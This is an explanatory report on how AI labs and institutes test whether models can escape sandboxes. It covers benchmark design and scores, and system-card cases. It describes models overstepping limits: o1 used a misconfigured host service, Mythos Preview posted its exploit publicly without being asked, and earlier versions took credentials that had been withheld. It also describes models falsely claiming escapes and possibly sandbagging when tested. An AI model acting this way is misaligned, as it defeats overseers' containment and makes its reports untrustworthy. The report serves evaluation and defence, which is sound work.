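# Sandbox escape tests of AI models: how labs test containment, what they publish, and the limits of testing themselves

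## What a sandbox is, and the three questions an escape test can ask

A sandbox is a computing environment in which an AI model can run commands without reaching anything outside it. AI companies, government institutes and independent testing organisations use sandboxes to measure what models can do, and many products now run models inside them too. A sandbox escape happens when a model reaches files, machines or networks that the sandbox should have closed off. A sandbox escape test checks whether, and under what conditions, this happens. Much of the published evidence comes from the companies that built the models, which often supplied the test and the sandbox too, so it matters exactly what each test measured.

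People argued about how to contain AI long before AI agents existed. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, ran two "AI-box" experiments over text chat. He played a superhuman AI, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could let it out. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours and would receive $10 in the first experiment, or $20 in the second, for refusing. Both gatekeepers let him out. In his later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* Yudkowsky reported three more runs for higher stakes. He won the first and lost the other two. The rules forbade either player to reveal anything but the outcome, so nobody can check what changed the gatekeepers' minds. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) focused on software security rather than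 persuasion. They divided containment into seven problems, including the choice of barriers, the trade-off between security and usability, human error, and alarms that shut a system down. Their main recommendation was to combine several dissimilar barriers, so that a flaw in one would not open the rest.

### An agent with a shell

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model with tools. The most important tool here is a shell, a text interface through which a person or program gives a computer commands. With a shell, an agent can read files, write and run programs, install software and try to contact other machines. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* starts from the point that a coding agent runs commands on somebody's computer as well as suggesting text.

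The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools in a test. It gives the model its instructions, passes each command to the sandbox, returns the output, and ends the run when the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built an open-source harness called Inspect. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which AISI published in August 2025, describes an arrangement in which the harness sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it.

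In ordinary computer security, a human intruder usually has to break into a machine before doing anything on it. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, point out that an AI agent's operators give it the ability to run code by design. Because the agent starts inside the sandbox, an escape test checks whether it can get out.

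### The layers around the agent

Containment means everything that keeps an agent within its permitted environment. AISI sorts the controls by whether they restrict the tools a model may use, its access to the host (the machine the sandbox runs on), or its access to networks.

The most common barrier between an agent and its host is a container, a lightweight sandbox that shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, explains in *Isolation Levels*, a guide to its test platform, that sharing a kernel is risky because code that takes over the kernel controls everything running on it. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel controls only the simulated computer and needs another flaw to reach the real one. In intermediate designs, a program imitates a kernel and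 handles the agent's requests before they reach the host.

METR's platform offers two levels of isolation. At "standard", the sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and the task's settings determine network access. At "strict", the platform removes special privileges and puts a hardened boundary between the sandbox and the host's kernel, and whoever sets up the test controls network access. None of METR's hardened boundaries supports graphics processors, the chips that run much AI work, so even a "strict" test must use an ordinary container for any part that needs one.

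Network rules determine which other machines the agent's commands can contact. METR's sandboxes start with no internet access, and an operator can then allow access to the whole internet or only to listed sites. These rules don't cover web search and similar tools that some model providers run on their own servers. METR advises its users to treat turning on such a tool as granting network access.

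Most programs depend on packages, ready-made pieces of software that programmers download from public collections. An operator who does not want agents to contact those collections directly can run a package proxy, an internal server that fetches packages for them. OpenAI used one in its research environment, partly to reduce direct contact with the outside and partly for reliability. Because the proxy needs its own route to the internet and agents need permission to send it requests, it is part of the sandbox's boundary, and a flaw in it can matter as much as a flaw in the container.

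Containment also covers credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give a program access to a service. An agent that finds a key can use it without breaking anything. If many test runs share one key, as they did for OpenAI's package server, agents in runs that should be separate can read and write in the same place.

Monitoring doesn't block ways out of a sandbox, but it can alert someone when one has opened. METR notes that isolation limits where an agent can go but not what it does, and recommends that a person review commands as they happen in high-risk runs. Babcock and colleagues wanted alarms placed where the contained system could neither study nor disable them. They also foresaw that developers might switch off an alarm that seemed to give too many false warnings.

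### Why test environments are rarely sealed

Babcock and colleagues found that disconnecting a machine from every network is not enough, because a system could still tamper with the test, the monitoring or the hardware. Disconnection also rules out much of what evaluators want to measure. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* explains that many of the institute's tests need outside services that AISI does not control. An agent may have to browse documentation, work with a code repository, or encounter hostile material on a web page so that evaluators can see how it reacts.

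OpenAI faced the same demands. It intended some workloads to run with no internet or tools, while others had limited access to packages or to web pages through a controlled cache. It later described these controls as a balance between security and usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

A bare environment can also spoil a test. AISI's researchers warn that an agent may take the emptiness as a sign that it is being tested, and may then behave differently or deliberately underperform. A more realistic environment gives better evidence about behaviour, but it usually has more connections to guard.

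Babcock and colleagues expected this conflict and described three grades of containment. "Heavy" containment might let a system answer only a few yes-or-no questions. "Medium" containment allows somewhat burdensome measures, such as live supervision by an independent monitor. "Light" containment covers measures convenient enough for everyday research, such as virtual machines, network firewalls and software sandboxes. Most of the barriers around today's agents are light by this scale. Babcock and colleagues doubted that light containment would hold a superintelligent system, though they thought it useful against weaker ones. They also worried that if a sandbox was too awkward to work in, a researcher might disable an essential part of it.

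### Testing with the safeguards off

Developers train released AI models to refuse certain requests, and may add classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous use. Evaluators often remove some of these safeguards when they test for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI runs cybersecurity tests without its production classifiers to estimate the most a model can do. If a classifier blocked half of the model's attempts, a low score might reflect the classifier, and the developer would not learn what someone who got around it could achieve.

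Testing a model without its safeguards is sound as measurement, but it makes a leak more dangerous. The agent that gets out is the version with the fewest restraints, and in a cybersecurity test it also has instructions to find and exploit weaknesses. This happened in July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI stressed afterwards that the models had been running without the safeguards, standing instructions and automatic review used in its products. That is relevant to judging the risk from the products, but it also means that containment depended almost entirely on the test environment.

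### Can it, will it, and does the boundary hold?

Suppose a plumber is working in a kitchen and the owner has locked the door to the rest of the house. The owner might want to know three things, each of which needs a different test: whether the plumber could open a poor lock, whether the plumber would open it without being asked, and whether the lock on this door is any good.

To test skill, the owner installs a lock with a known fault and asks the plumber to get through it. For an AI model, this is the capability question, which Marchand and colleagues test with their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench. They tell the model that it is in a container and that its goal is to escape, but not which weakness they have planted. As in other capture-the-flag exercises, the model succeeds by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. The flag is outside the container, so producing it is good evidence that the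 model got out. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes is still inside a second sandbox.

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (2026) reports that models could reliably escape common misconfigurations "when prompted to do so". A high score therefore shows that a model can escape a poorly configured sandbox on request. It does not show whether the model would try to escape without being prompted, or whether it could escape a better-configured sandbox.

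To test honesty, the owner again fits a faulty lock, but this time asks only for a repair to the tap and leaves the right spanner in the hallway. This is the propensity question of what a model does when nobody has told it to escape. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of this kind at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Siren gives a model routine work in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help finish the work. The instructions may add urgency or stress what is at stake, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026). They do not give permission to leave.

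Propensity also comes in degrees. Siren records whether the model looked or tried to reach outside, whether it used the bait, and, most seriously, whether it used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario would allow. Anthropic cautions that the resulting rates do not estimate how often models do these things in real use. Every scenario includes a security weakness and a temptation to exploit it, while most real work includes neither. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave unusually well.

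The remaining question is whether the sandbox withstands attack. The developer leaves the real defences in place and has someone try to break out. In this kind of test, called a red-team exercise, someone plays the attacker to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. In tests of AI containment, the model itself often plays that part. A successful escape reveals a way out that the developer can close. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because it shows only that this attacker, with this much time and effort, did not find a way through this configuration. The next model may be better at finding one. Babcock and colleagues had reason to be cautious about the sandboxing software itself, because every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined had had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years.

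A sandbox can also fail without the model exploiting a flaw. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at the security company Forescout, distinguishes the 2026 incidents in which models exploited flaws from those in which configuration errors had left a route to the internet open. In some of the latter, the models had been told that they were working in a simulation. An incident with an open route reveals little about a model's ability to break out, and if the model had been told it was in a simulation, the incident is also weak evidence about its honesty. It is still strong evidence that the sandbox's operator had not checked the configuration.

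Escaping the sandbox by any of these routes is different from a model copying itself. A model's weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it responds. In the arrangements that AISI and METR describe, the model runs elsewhere and only its commands run inside the sandbox. An agent that escapes can therefore send commands to new places, perhaps including the public internet, but its weights stay where they are. To copy itself, it would have to reach the systems that store the weights, move the files out, and find other computers able to run them. The two risks are connected, because breaking into the developer's own infrastructure could be a step towards the weights.

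Developers publish many of their findings on these matters in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and tests and usually accompany its release. Marchand and colleagues recount an early case from OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model. During a capture-the-flag exercise, o1 found a misconfigured service on the machine hosting the test and used it to read protected files. This was clear evidence of a weak boundary and of some skill in exploiting it. It was less clear evidence of propensity, because the evaluators had given the model a hacking task, and a model looking for a flag may not distinguish between the vulnerability it was meant to exploit and an accidental misconfiguration.

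## Benchmarks that measure escape from deliberately weakened sandboxes

SandboxEscapeBench measures whether models can escape a sandbox when told to, and has 18 public tasks. Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and AISI, published their first results in March 2026 and added newer models in a later revision. None of the researchers lists an affiliation with a company whose models they tested.

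### A container inside a virtual machine

The model starts with a shell in a Linux container, and in most tasks it has administrator rights there. It can reach the internet and the container's host machine, but it has no search tool. Its instructions describe it as a researcher helping an ethical security company and permit it to do whatever the challenge requires. They also give the flag's location on the host. If the model replies without running a command, the harness prompts it to continue.

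The "host" in these tasks is the virtual machine around the container, and the flag is a file on that machine. The harness passes each command through the virtual machine into the container. The scoring program accepts only the exact string, so a model gets no credit for inventing a flag or describing an escape that never happened.

Marchand and colleagues assume an attacker that can already run code in the container and has no deadline except its budget. Nobody watches it and no intrusion-detection system is running, so it has no need to hide. They exclude attacks on the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machine), attacks through the physical behaviour of the hardware, and attempts to persuade the staff. The benchmark therefore tests the boundary between a container and its host. The scores don't measure the strength of the virtual machine, which is there to keep the experiment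 safe.

### Eighteen planted weaknesses

The tasks cover three layers of software. Four concern orchestration software, which manages many containers across many machines. Eight concern the runtime, which creates and starts containers, and the settings it applies to them. Six concern the host's kernel. Marchand and colleagues left out flaws in particular applications, because those vary from one system to the next, and hardware flaws, because testing them requires special equipment.

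Some tasks contain a configuration mistake, such as a container with far more privileges than it needs, and others contain old software with a published flaw. The researchers chose weaknesses that occur in real systems and already had published working attacks, so no task requires a new discovery. The survey they took their layers from lists more than 200 weaknesses, so the 18 tasks cover only a sample.

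A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how hard a professional would find it. The easiest tasks should take a professional less than ten minutes and the hardest one to two hours. Three tasks are at level 1, three at level 2, seven at level 3, two at level 4 and three at level 5. For the revised version, two more experts rated the tasks without seeing the first ratings. Their agreement was 0.816 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

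That is a good score, but the experts still disagreed about individual tasks. Depending on the pair, two experts gave the same rating to only nine, ten or eleven of the 18. One expert moved two tasks from level 3 to level 5 and one from level 5 to level 3. The time estimates overlap too, since three level-3 tasks are also estimated at one to two hours. The ratings separate easy tasks from hard ones well enough, but a model's exact score at level 4, which has only two tasks, depends heavily on who rated the tasks.

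The researchers wrote a working solution for every task and checked that a model given the solution could retrieve the flag, to rule out broken tasks as a cause of failure. In the real test, each model attempted each task five times, for a total of 90 runs per model. In the first round, each run had a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

### What the first models could do

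OpenAI's GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs (95% confidence interval 40% to 60%), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in 49% (39% to 59%). GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-5, escaped in 27% (19% to 37%). Smaller models escaped less often, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 18% and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B at 16%.

Success rates dropped steeply with difficulty, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 succeeded in every run that counted at levels 1 and 2, which consist mostly of configuration mistakes. At level 3, both models' success rates fell to 0.40 (0.26 to 0.56). Marchand and colleagues report no successes at levels 4 and 5.

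The researchers' full table contradicts that last statement. It lists two successes in five runs for Opus 4.5 at one level-5 task. Opus 4.5 had found an unintended way through the same task during development, so the researchers may have discounted those runs, but they do not explain the difference. The table also lists an overall rate of 0.52 for Opus 4.5 instead of 0.49. Errors had interrupted some of its runs, and the table's rate is based on 44 successes in 84 runs, while 44 successes in the planned 90 runs would be 0.49. Neither discrepancy changes the overall finding that the best models of early 2026 exploited careless mistakes easily and most of the harder flaws rarely or never.

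Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, divides an attack into finding a weakness and exploit development, which means using a known weakness to make a system do something it should not allow. Marchand and colleagues tried to separate the two by rerunning some tasks with a hint that named the planted weakness. With the hint, Opus 4.5 doubled its success rate on the hard tasks and needed far fewer tokens, so much of its difficulty had been in finding the flaw. GPT-5 improved early in its runs, but its final results hardly changed. It seems to have been limited more by its ability to exploit a known flaw, although the researchers also suggest that the hint may have narrowed its search too soon.

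### Refusing, giving up and claiming success

GPT-5.2 scored unexpectedly far below its predecessor. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened some of its skills as an agent. Their transcripts suggest a simpler possibility, that it often refused or gave up early. GPT-5.2 refused three of the 18 tasks within its first five messages. In 92% of the failures the researchers examined, it stopped running commands before its budget ran out, often after 20 or 30 commands and with a statement that the task was impossible or beyond its abilities. A search found refusal phrases in about 46% of its runs. In some runs, it would not continue without an exact form of authorisation.

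The researchers did not try to overcome models' refusals, so GPT-5.2's result reflects both capability and willingness. It could understate what the model would do for someone who got past its refusals. The Claude models kept working on nearly every failed task until they ran out of tokens, so their failures are better evidence of what they couldn't do within the budget.

Other models claimed to have escaped when they had not. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, falsely claimed success in 70% of the failures examined. It submitted an average of 12 wrong flags per run, and 55 in one run. GPT-OSS-120B made false claims in 30% of its failures. An evaluator relying on the models' own reports would have recorded many escapes that never happened.

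Marchand and colleagues used Opus 4.5 to read and classify the transcripts, even though it was one of the models under test, and the Claude models did best in that classification. Simple counts of commands, prompts to continue and refusal phrases, which require no judgement from a model, gave much the same results. Without such support, relying on Opus 4.5 would be a serious weakness.

### Success per run and success in five runs

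The revised version adds several newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected users because of its ability to attack software. Mythos Preview solved all 18 tasks at least once, but failed 14 of its 90 runs.

Mythos Preview succeeded in 76 of 90 runs, a success rate of 84% per run. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With five attempts at each task, Mythos Preview solved all 18 tasks, for a pass@5 of 100%.

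The gap between the success rate per run and pass@5 depends on how the failures are distributed across tasks. Mythos Preview's 14 failures were spread over six tasks, and it succeeded in at least one of its five runs on each, so its pass@5 was 100%. If it had instead failed all five runs on each of two tasks and four runs on other tasks, its success rate per run would still be 0.84, but its pass@5 would be 16 out of 18, or 89%.

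The same distinction explains the 56% figure for Opus 4.5. The model solved ten of the 18 tasks at least once, which is a pass@5 of 56%, while its success rate per run was 0.49 or 0.52, depending on how interrupted runs are treated. The 100% for Mythos Preview and the 0.49 for Opus 4.5 are different measures, so they are not directly comparable. The table below gives both measures, with pass@5 counted from the full results of Marchand and colleagues.

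| Model | Tokens per run | Success per run (95% interval) | Tasks solved at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 0.84 (0.76–0.91) | 18 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 100 million | 0.68 (0.57–0.77) | 14 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 0.66 (0.55–0.75) | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 0.64 (0.54–0.74) | 15 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 0.52 (0.42–0.63) | 10 of 18 |
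| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 0.49 (0.39–0.60) | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 0.27 (0.19–0.37) | 6 of 18 |

The choice of measure can change how models rank. GPT-5.5 succeeded in slightly fewer runs than GPT-5.4-Pro but solved one more task. Pass@5 is the more useful measure of whether a model can escape at all. An operator who wants to know how often a single agent would escape a sandbox with one of these faults needs the success rate per run.

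Pass@5 is also the less stable of the two. Mythos Preview solved one level-4 task in only one run out of five. If its true success rate there is 0.2, the chance of at least one success in five new runs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Multiplying this by the corresponding chances for the other tasks it sometimes failed gives a chance of roughly 60% that it would solve all 18 again. Mythos Preview did solve every task at least once, but it could easily solve only 17 if the experiment were repeated.

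All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs ended with a broken sandbox. Marchand and colleagues searched the records for runs that ended in an unbroken series of identical failures, a sign that the container or virtual machine had stopped working. In Mythos Preview's typical failed run, these failures began only 16% of the way through, and the model could do nothing useful after that. Crashes also accounted for 20 of the 31 failures by Opus 4.6 and 15 of the 32 by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 used refusal phrases in more than a third of its runs, but mostly after the sandbox had broken, so its refusals had little effect on its score.

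Excluding the crashed runs would give Mythos Preview 76 successes out of 76, which would overstate its success rate because the model's own actions often caused the crash. A failed kernel attack can bring the machine down, and an agent can also delete a file that it needs. In a working system, a crash might alert somebody, but SandboxEscapeBench has nobody to alert, so a crashed run counts only as a missing flag.

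### The effect of the token budget

The newer models had 40 times as many tokens per run as the older ones, which may explain some of the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5. A fair comparison would cut off the newer models' runs at 2.5 million tokens, or give the older models 100 million.

Marchand and colleagues had already found in the first round that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. They calculated this from existing runs by counting how many would still have succeeded if the harness had stopped them earlier. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of the software used to build sandboxes, cites a study by Folkerts and colleagues that found the same relationship in other tests of dangerous capabilities. It held for models up to Opus 4.6, with no sign of levelling off.

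The pattern is an average over many different weaknesses, and individual tasks may not follow it. In some tasks, the successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, as if the model had to do a fixed amount of work before it could succeed, so one long run is better than several short ones. In other tasks, the number of tokens used before success varied widely, and an attacker might do better to start many runs and hope that one succeeds early. Marchand and colleagues warn that a lack of successes at a small budget, such as 100,000 tokens, does not rule out an escape.

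Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, propose using cost as a rough measure of how secure a test environment is. An evaluator could tell an agent to cheat, give it a $10,000 budget, and treat the environment as secure for practical purposes if the agent had not broken it when the money ran out. They admit that this guarantees nothing, but it is more exact than reporting only that the model did not escape, which means little without the number of attempts and the cost of each. Many first-round runs cost only about a dollar, so $10,000 would buy about ten thousand such attempts, whereas each model in that round had five at each task.

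The limit of 2.5 million tokens probably lowered the scores of the Claude models, which used all of them. GPT-5.2 usually stopped early with most of its tokens unused, so a higher limit might have changed its score very little.

### Ways out that the designers had not planned

While building the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found four routes to the flag that they hadn't intended. In two cases, a model logged in to the virtual machine with default credentials, without using the weakness planted in the container. In the other two, the researchers had installed an old kernel for a particular flaw, and the model used a different one. The researchers replaced the credentials, removed the kernel feature that the task didn't need, and withdrew a privilege that had made one of the routes possible. They also began checking the transcripts of successful runs to see how each model had reached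 the flag.

Marchand and colleagues want each task to be solvable only by a model that has the skill it tests, and they want the flag to be proof that the model solved the task. In all four of these cases, the flag proved that the model had got out of the container, but not that it had the skill the task was named for. In one of the two kernel cases, Opus 4.5 solved a level-5 task through an easier flaw that the benchmark rates at level 3 elsewhere. Oddly, Opus 4.5 failed all five of its scored runs at the task built around that easier flaw, which suggests that the details of an environment can matter a lot.

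Unplanned escapes also matter to people who run agents. AISI treats these discoveries as a sign of how easily gaps appear, even when the people building the containers are thinking about security. The team meant to build a container with exactly one hole but accidentally made others, and people trying to build a container with no holes can make the same mistakes.

Abdelnabi and colleagues describe this as a general problem for tests of hacking ability. An agent that can find flaws in the target may also find flaws in the test, and those may be easier to find. They conclude that the test environment has to be more secure than the target. They also suggest putting canaries in places the agent should not be able to reach. Canaries are hidden random values that an honest solver would have no reason to read, so if one appears in an agent's output, the evaluator knows that the agent went out of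 bounds. In an escape benchmark, canaries in the outermost layers could show whether a model had gone further than the flag.

Publishing a benchmark can also make its scores misleading, because later models may train on the tasks and their solutions. The public version of SandboxEscapeBench contains only known kinds of weakness, and AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations, both for security and to protect the integrity of the test. A model that did well on the public tasks and badly on the private ones would probably be relying on memory. However, outsiders cannot inspect the private tasks or reproduce the results.

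Keeping tasks private only partly solves the problem, because the underlying weaknesses are also public. The published software flaws in the open set date from 2016 to 2024, and people have written about them at length. In one of the credential cases, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the default credential from public sources. Real attackers also draw on this kind of knowledge, so it doesn't invalidate the result, but a high score may depend on recognising old flaws and may not carry over to new ones.

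### Testing the sandbox instead of the model

SandboxEscapeBench tests different models against a fixed set of weaknesses, but an operator usually needs to check a particular sandbox without knowing for certain what will run in it. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) does this with 51 small programs, written by hand, that each try to do something untrusted code might do. The programs run inside the environment being checked, and no model takes part during the tests. They do the same thing every time, so a change in the results reflects a change in the environment.

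Nineteen of the tests check whether a program can gather information about the system, its directories and its files. Seventeen check whether it can change files or their permissions, eight whether it can contact the outside world, and seven whether it can do something openly destructive, such as exhausting the disk or shutting the machine down. A program that succeeds has not necessarily found a fault, because most software needs to know the time zone and has good reason to create files. Rabin and colleagues intend the results as a list that an operator can compare with what the sandbox is supposed to allow.

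Rabin and colleagues tried the suite on an installation of Dyff, an open-source system for assessing AI models. The tests largely confirmed that Dyff's restrictions worked as intended, but they also revealed some settings that were visible from inside the container, which led the team to review its configuration. This is a modest finding from a single system, but an operator can fix this kind of fault before a model finds it. Such checks seem to be needed, since Rabin and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges, and they have seen researchers run model-written code directly on their own laptops.

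A sandbox can pass SandboxEval and still have a flaw that the tests don't cover. The benchmark's programs attempt 51 known actions and do not adapt when one fails, whereas a capable model can combine several harmless-looking permissions to escape.

People can also use the tasks in SandboxEscapeBench to compare sandboxes. Edera used them to evaluate its own product and reported "zero escapes" in its *Container Escape Benchmark*. It ran 14 of the 18 scenarios on a live system and assessed the other four without running them, because they depend on a kernel version or component that its product doesn't contain. That argument is reasonable, but it is not a test, and it comes from the company that sells the product. Independent comparisons are scarce. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never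 compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark.

### What planted weaknesses cannot show

In their summary for the ICML machine-learning conference, Marchand and colleagues limit their finding to cases "when vulnerabilities are added". In the paper, they also conclude that a correctly configured, up-to-date container was still adequate for the models of the time, because every successful escape in the first round used a known weakness. That observation gives their conclusion only limited support, because every task contained a known way out, so a model had little reason to use its budget looking for an unknown one. Marchand and colleagues seem to have had doubts too, since they advise developers to treat ordinary Docker containers as insufficient by default.

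Mythos Preview makes the conclusion harder to rely on. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model can find complex vulnerabilities, turn them into working attacks and combine several attacks. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, describes a staged test by Anthropic in which the model got out of a container by a multi-step route it had developed itself. A benchmark of known flaws cannot measure the ability to find new ones. Mythos Preview has also already solved every task at least once, so a stronger model could not score higher on pass@5.

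The benchmark also leaves out the barriers that careful operators rely on most. By 2021, OpenAI's researchers had decided that ordinary containers were too weak for running code written by a model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes their use of a runtime that imitates the host's resources instead of sharing them, together with strict firewall rules. Marchand and colleagues note that large providers typically use this kind of barrier or small virtual machines, while much open-source agent software still uses plain Docker. Their results apply most directly to the software that uses plain Docker.

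Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) say in *Airlock* that reviews of recent incidents show determined agents escaping from virtual machines, which are stronger barriers than containers, as well as from containers themselves. They are proposing a new defence, so they have an interest in showing that the existing ones are inadequate. But their claim concerns the boundary that SandboxEscapeBench relies on without testing, so no score on the benchmark, high or low, shows whether a model could escape from a virtual machine.

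Marchand and colleagues plan further tests that look for previously unknown flaws. Unlike the current tests, these will have no reference solutions, because nobody can write one for a flaw that hasn't been found. When a model fails, the evaluators will not know whether escape was possible.

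## Staged escape tests as the labs' system cards report them

SandboxEscapeBench measures how models handle weaknesses that researchers planted. In system cards, developers also describe what happened in their own test environments, sometimes as a score and sometimes as a single anecdote. In some of these cases a model left its sandbox because someone told it to, while in others it went somewhere no one had told it to go. News reports of the best-known case often failed to distinguish between the two.

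### The o1 case: a broken task on a misconfigured host

OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, published in September 2024, describes tests of o1-preview, an early model in a series trained to reason before answering. The tests included more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges from hacking competitions. One challenge required the model to find a flaw in software running in a separate container and use it to retrieve the flag. A bug in the test system stopped that container from starting, so the challenge could not be solved as intended.

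When the model couldn't connect, it treated a network fault as a possible cause and searched the test network for the container. The search instead turned up the service that managed containers on the host, which a configuration mistake had left accessible. The model used this service to locate the broken container and briefly tried to repair it. When that failed, it started a modified copy that revealed the flag.

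OpenAI called this behaviour benign and similar to the troubleshooting it expects from its models. It also saw elements of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same useful resources. When the model could not reach its goal the intended way, it gained access to the host and reached the goal another way. Both descriptions fit. A human engineer might have done the same, but would probably also have told someone that the test was broken.

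The escape required little hacking skill. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low, and a version with about the same ability solved only 7.3% of the professional-level challenges, with 12 attempts at each. OpenAI also stated that its test system remained secure because the system did not rely on the container or the virtual machine for security. OpenAI did not name the barriers the system did rely on, so readers cannot check this claim.

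The model was a research version of o1-preview without the safety training added before release. OpenAI (2024) published a separate card for the finished o1 that December and reported that o1 had not shown the same "reward hacking" (reaching a goal by an unintended shortcut) in its cybersecurity tests. This is only weak evidence that the model changed, because o1 may never have faced a broken task with the same service left open.

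### What Mythos Preview did when told to escape

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, describes the most widely reported staged escape. During behavioural testing, Anthropic gave an earlier version of the model, already in use inside the company, control of a secured sandbox computer. A simulated user told the model to try to escape and to find a way to message the researcher running the test.

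The sandbox was supposed to reach only a few chosen services. The model developed what Anthropic calls a "moderately sophisticated multi-step exploit" and gained broad internet access. It then sent the researcher an unexpected email.

All of this followed from the instructions. The model also posted details of its exploit, without being asked, on several hard-to-find but public websites. Anthropic calls the posting an "unasked-for effort to demonstrate its success" and describes the episode under a heading about leaking information during a requested escape.

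The escape is evidence of the model's capability and the posting of its propensity, although the posting was a single event in an unusual situation. A model that has just been told to break out and report its success may apply its remaining limits less strictly. But the model was asked only to message one researcher, and that request did not give it permission to publish the attack.

Anthropic's wording makes the two parts needlessly hard to separate. After reporting that the model had succeeded, Anthropic writes that it "went on to take additional, more concerning actions", then describes the internet exploit, the email and the posting in turn. The exploit was probably the escape itself, or part of it, because the model needed a route out to contact the researcher and Anthropic calls only the posting unasked-for. But the wording could lead a reader to conclude that the model first escaped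 and then went online on its own initiative.

Anthropic does not state how many times it ran the test or how often the model escaped. The reported success could have come on the only attempt or after many failures. It shows that the escape was possible, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate like those in SandboxEscapeBench.

### The footnote on weights and internal systems

Anthropic says in a footnote that the incident "does not demonstrate the model fully escaping containment". The sandbox computer was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights, and systems that handle weights have substantial additional security. In this test, the model did not show that it could reach any of Anthropic's internal systems or services, or access its own weights, which it would need to operate fully independently of the company.

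The model had therefore broken through one barrier, the sandbox's network restriction, without copying itself. But this does not show that the other barriers would have held, because the simulated user had not asked the model to reach the weights or the internal systems, and Anthropic does not say in the footnote whether it tried.

The qualifier "in this test" also matters, because Anthropic reports in the same list of incidents that earlier versions of Mythos Preview searched for credentials and tried to get around sandboxing. In several cases, they obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's own models. They occasionally did this after the surrounding software had warned them not to work around an obstacle.

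The models made these attempts on their own initiative to deal with a task, so the attempts are better evidence of propensity than the staged escape. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents of various kinds during internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions. It believes later training greatly improved the final model, but adds that the tendencies "do not appear to be completely absent".

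A review before internal use had missed the worst of this behaviour. For the first time, Anthropic had kept a new model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while staff tested it. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys, and it refused even under pressure. Anthropic later concluded that the review had included too little of the long, independent work in which the serious incidents occurred. Automated testers had trouble imitating very long sessions, and the short deadline had encouraged staff to look for blatant failures.

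The card also reports that an outside tester, whom Anthropic does not name, found an early snapshot of the model highly capable of escaping sandboxes through known flaws and configuration mistakes. In a harder test, with a properly configured sandbox and modern patches, the model found no new way out. The tester regarded the results as a lower bound because performance was still improving at the token limit.

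That failure may be consistent with the escape in Anthropic's own test. Anthropic's sandbox may have been easier to escape than the outside tester's, or the model may have had more time. Either explanation would matter to someone choosing a sandbox, but Anthropic does not describe its sandbox's configuration or the flaws the model used, so readers cannot tell which is correct.

### How the escape became a headline

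The headline of Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) omits that the model had been instructed to attempt an escape. The article's first sentence reports that the model went online "without authorisation", and the instruction appears only in the next paragraph. The sandbox's rules did forbid broad internet access, but the simulated user had asked the model to get around them. "Without authorisation" would have been accurate for the public posting.

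The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* has a similar omission. It lists the escape as the first example of "reckless, deceptive, and unauthorized actions" without mentioning in that passage that the escape was part of the assignment. This makes the episode look like a model breaking out on its own initiative to finish some other job.

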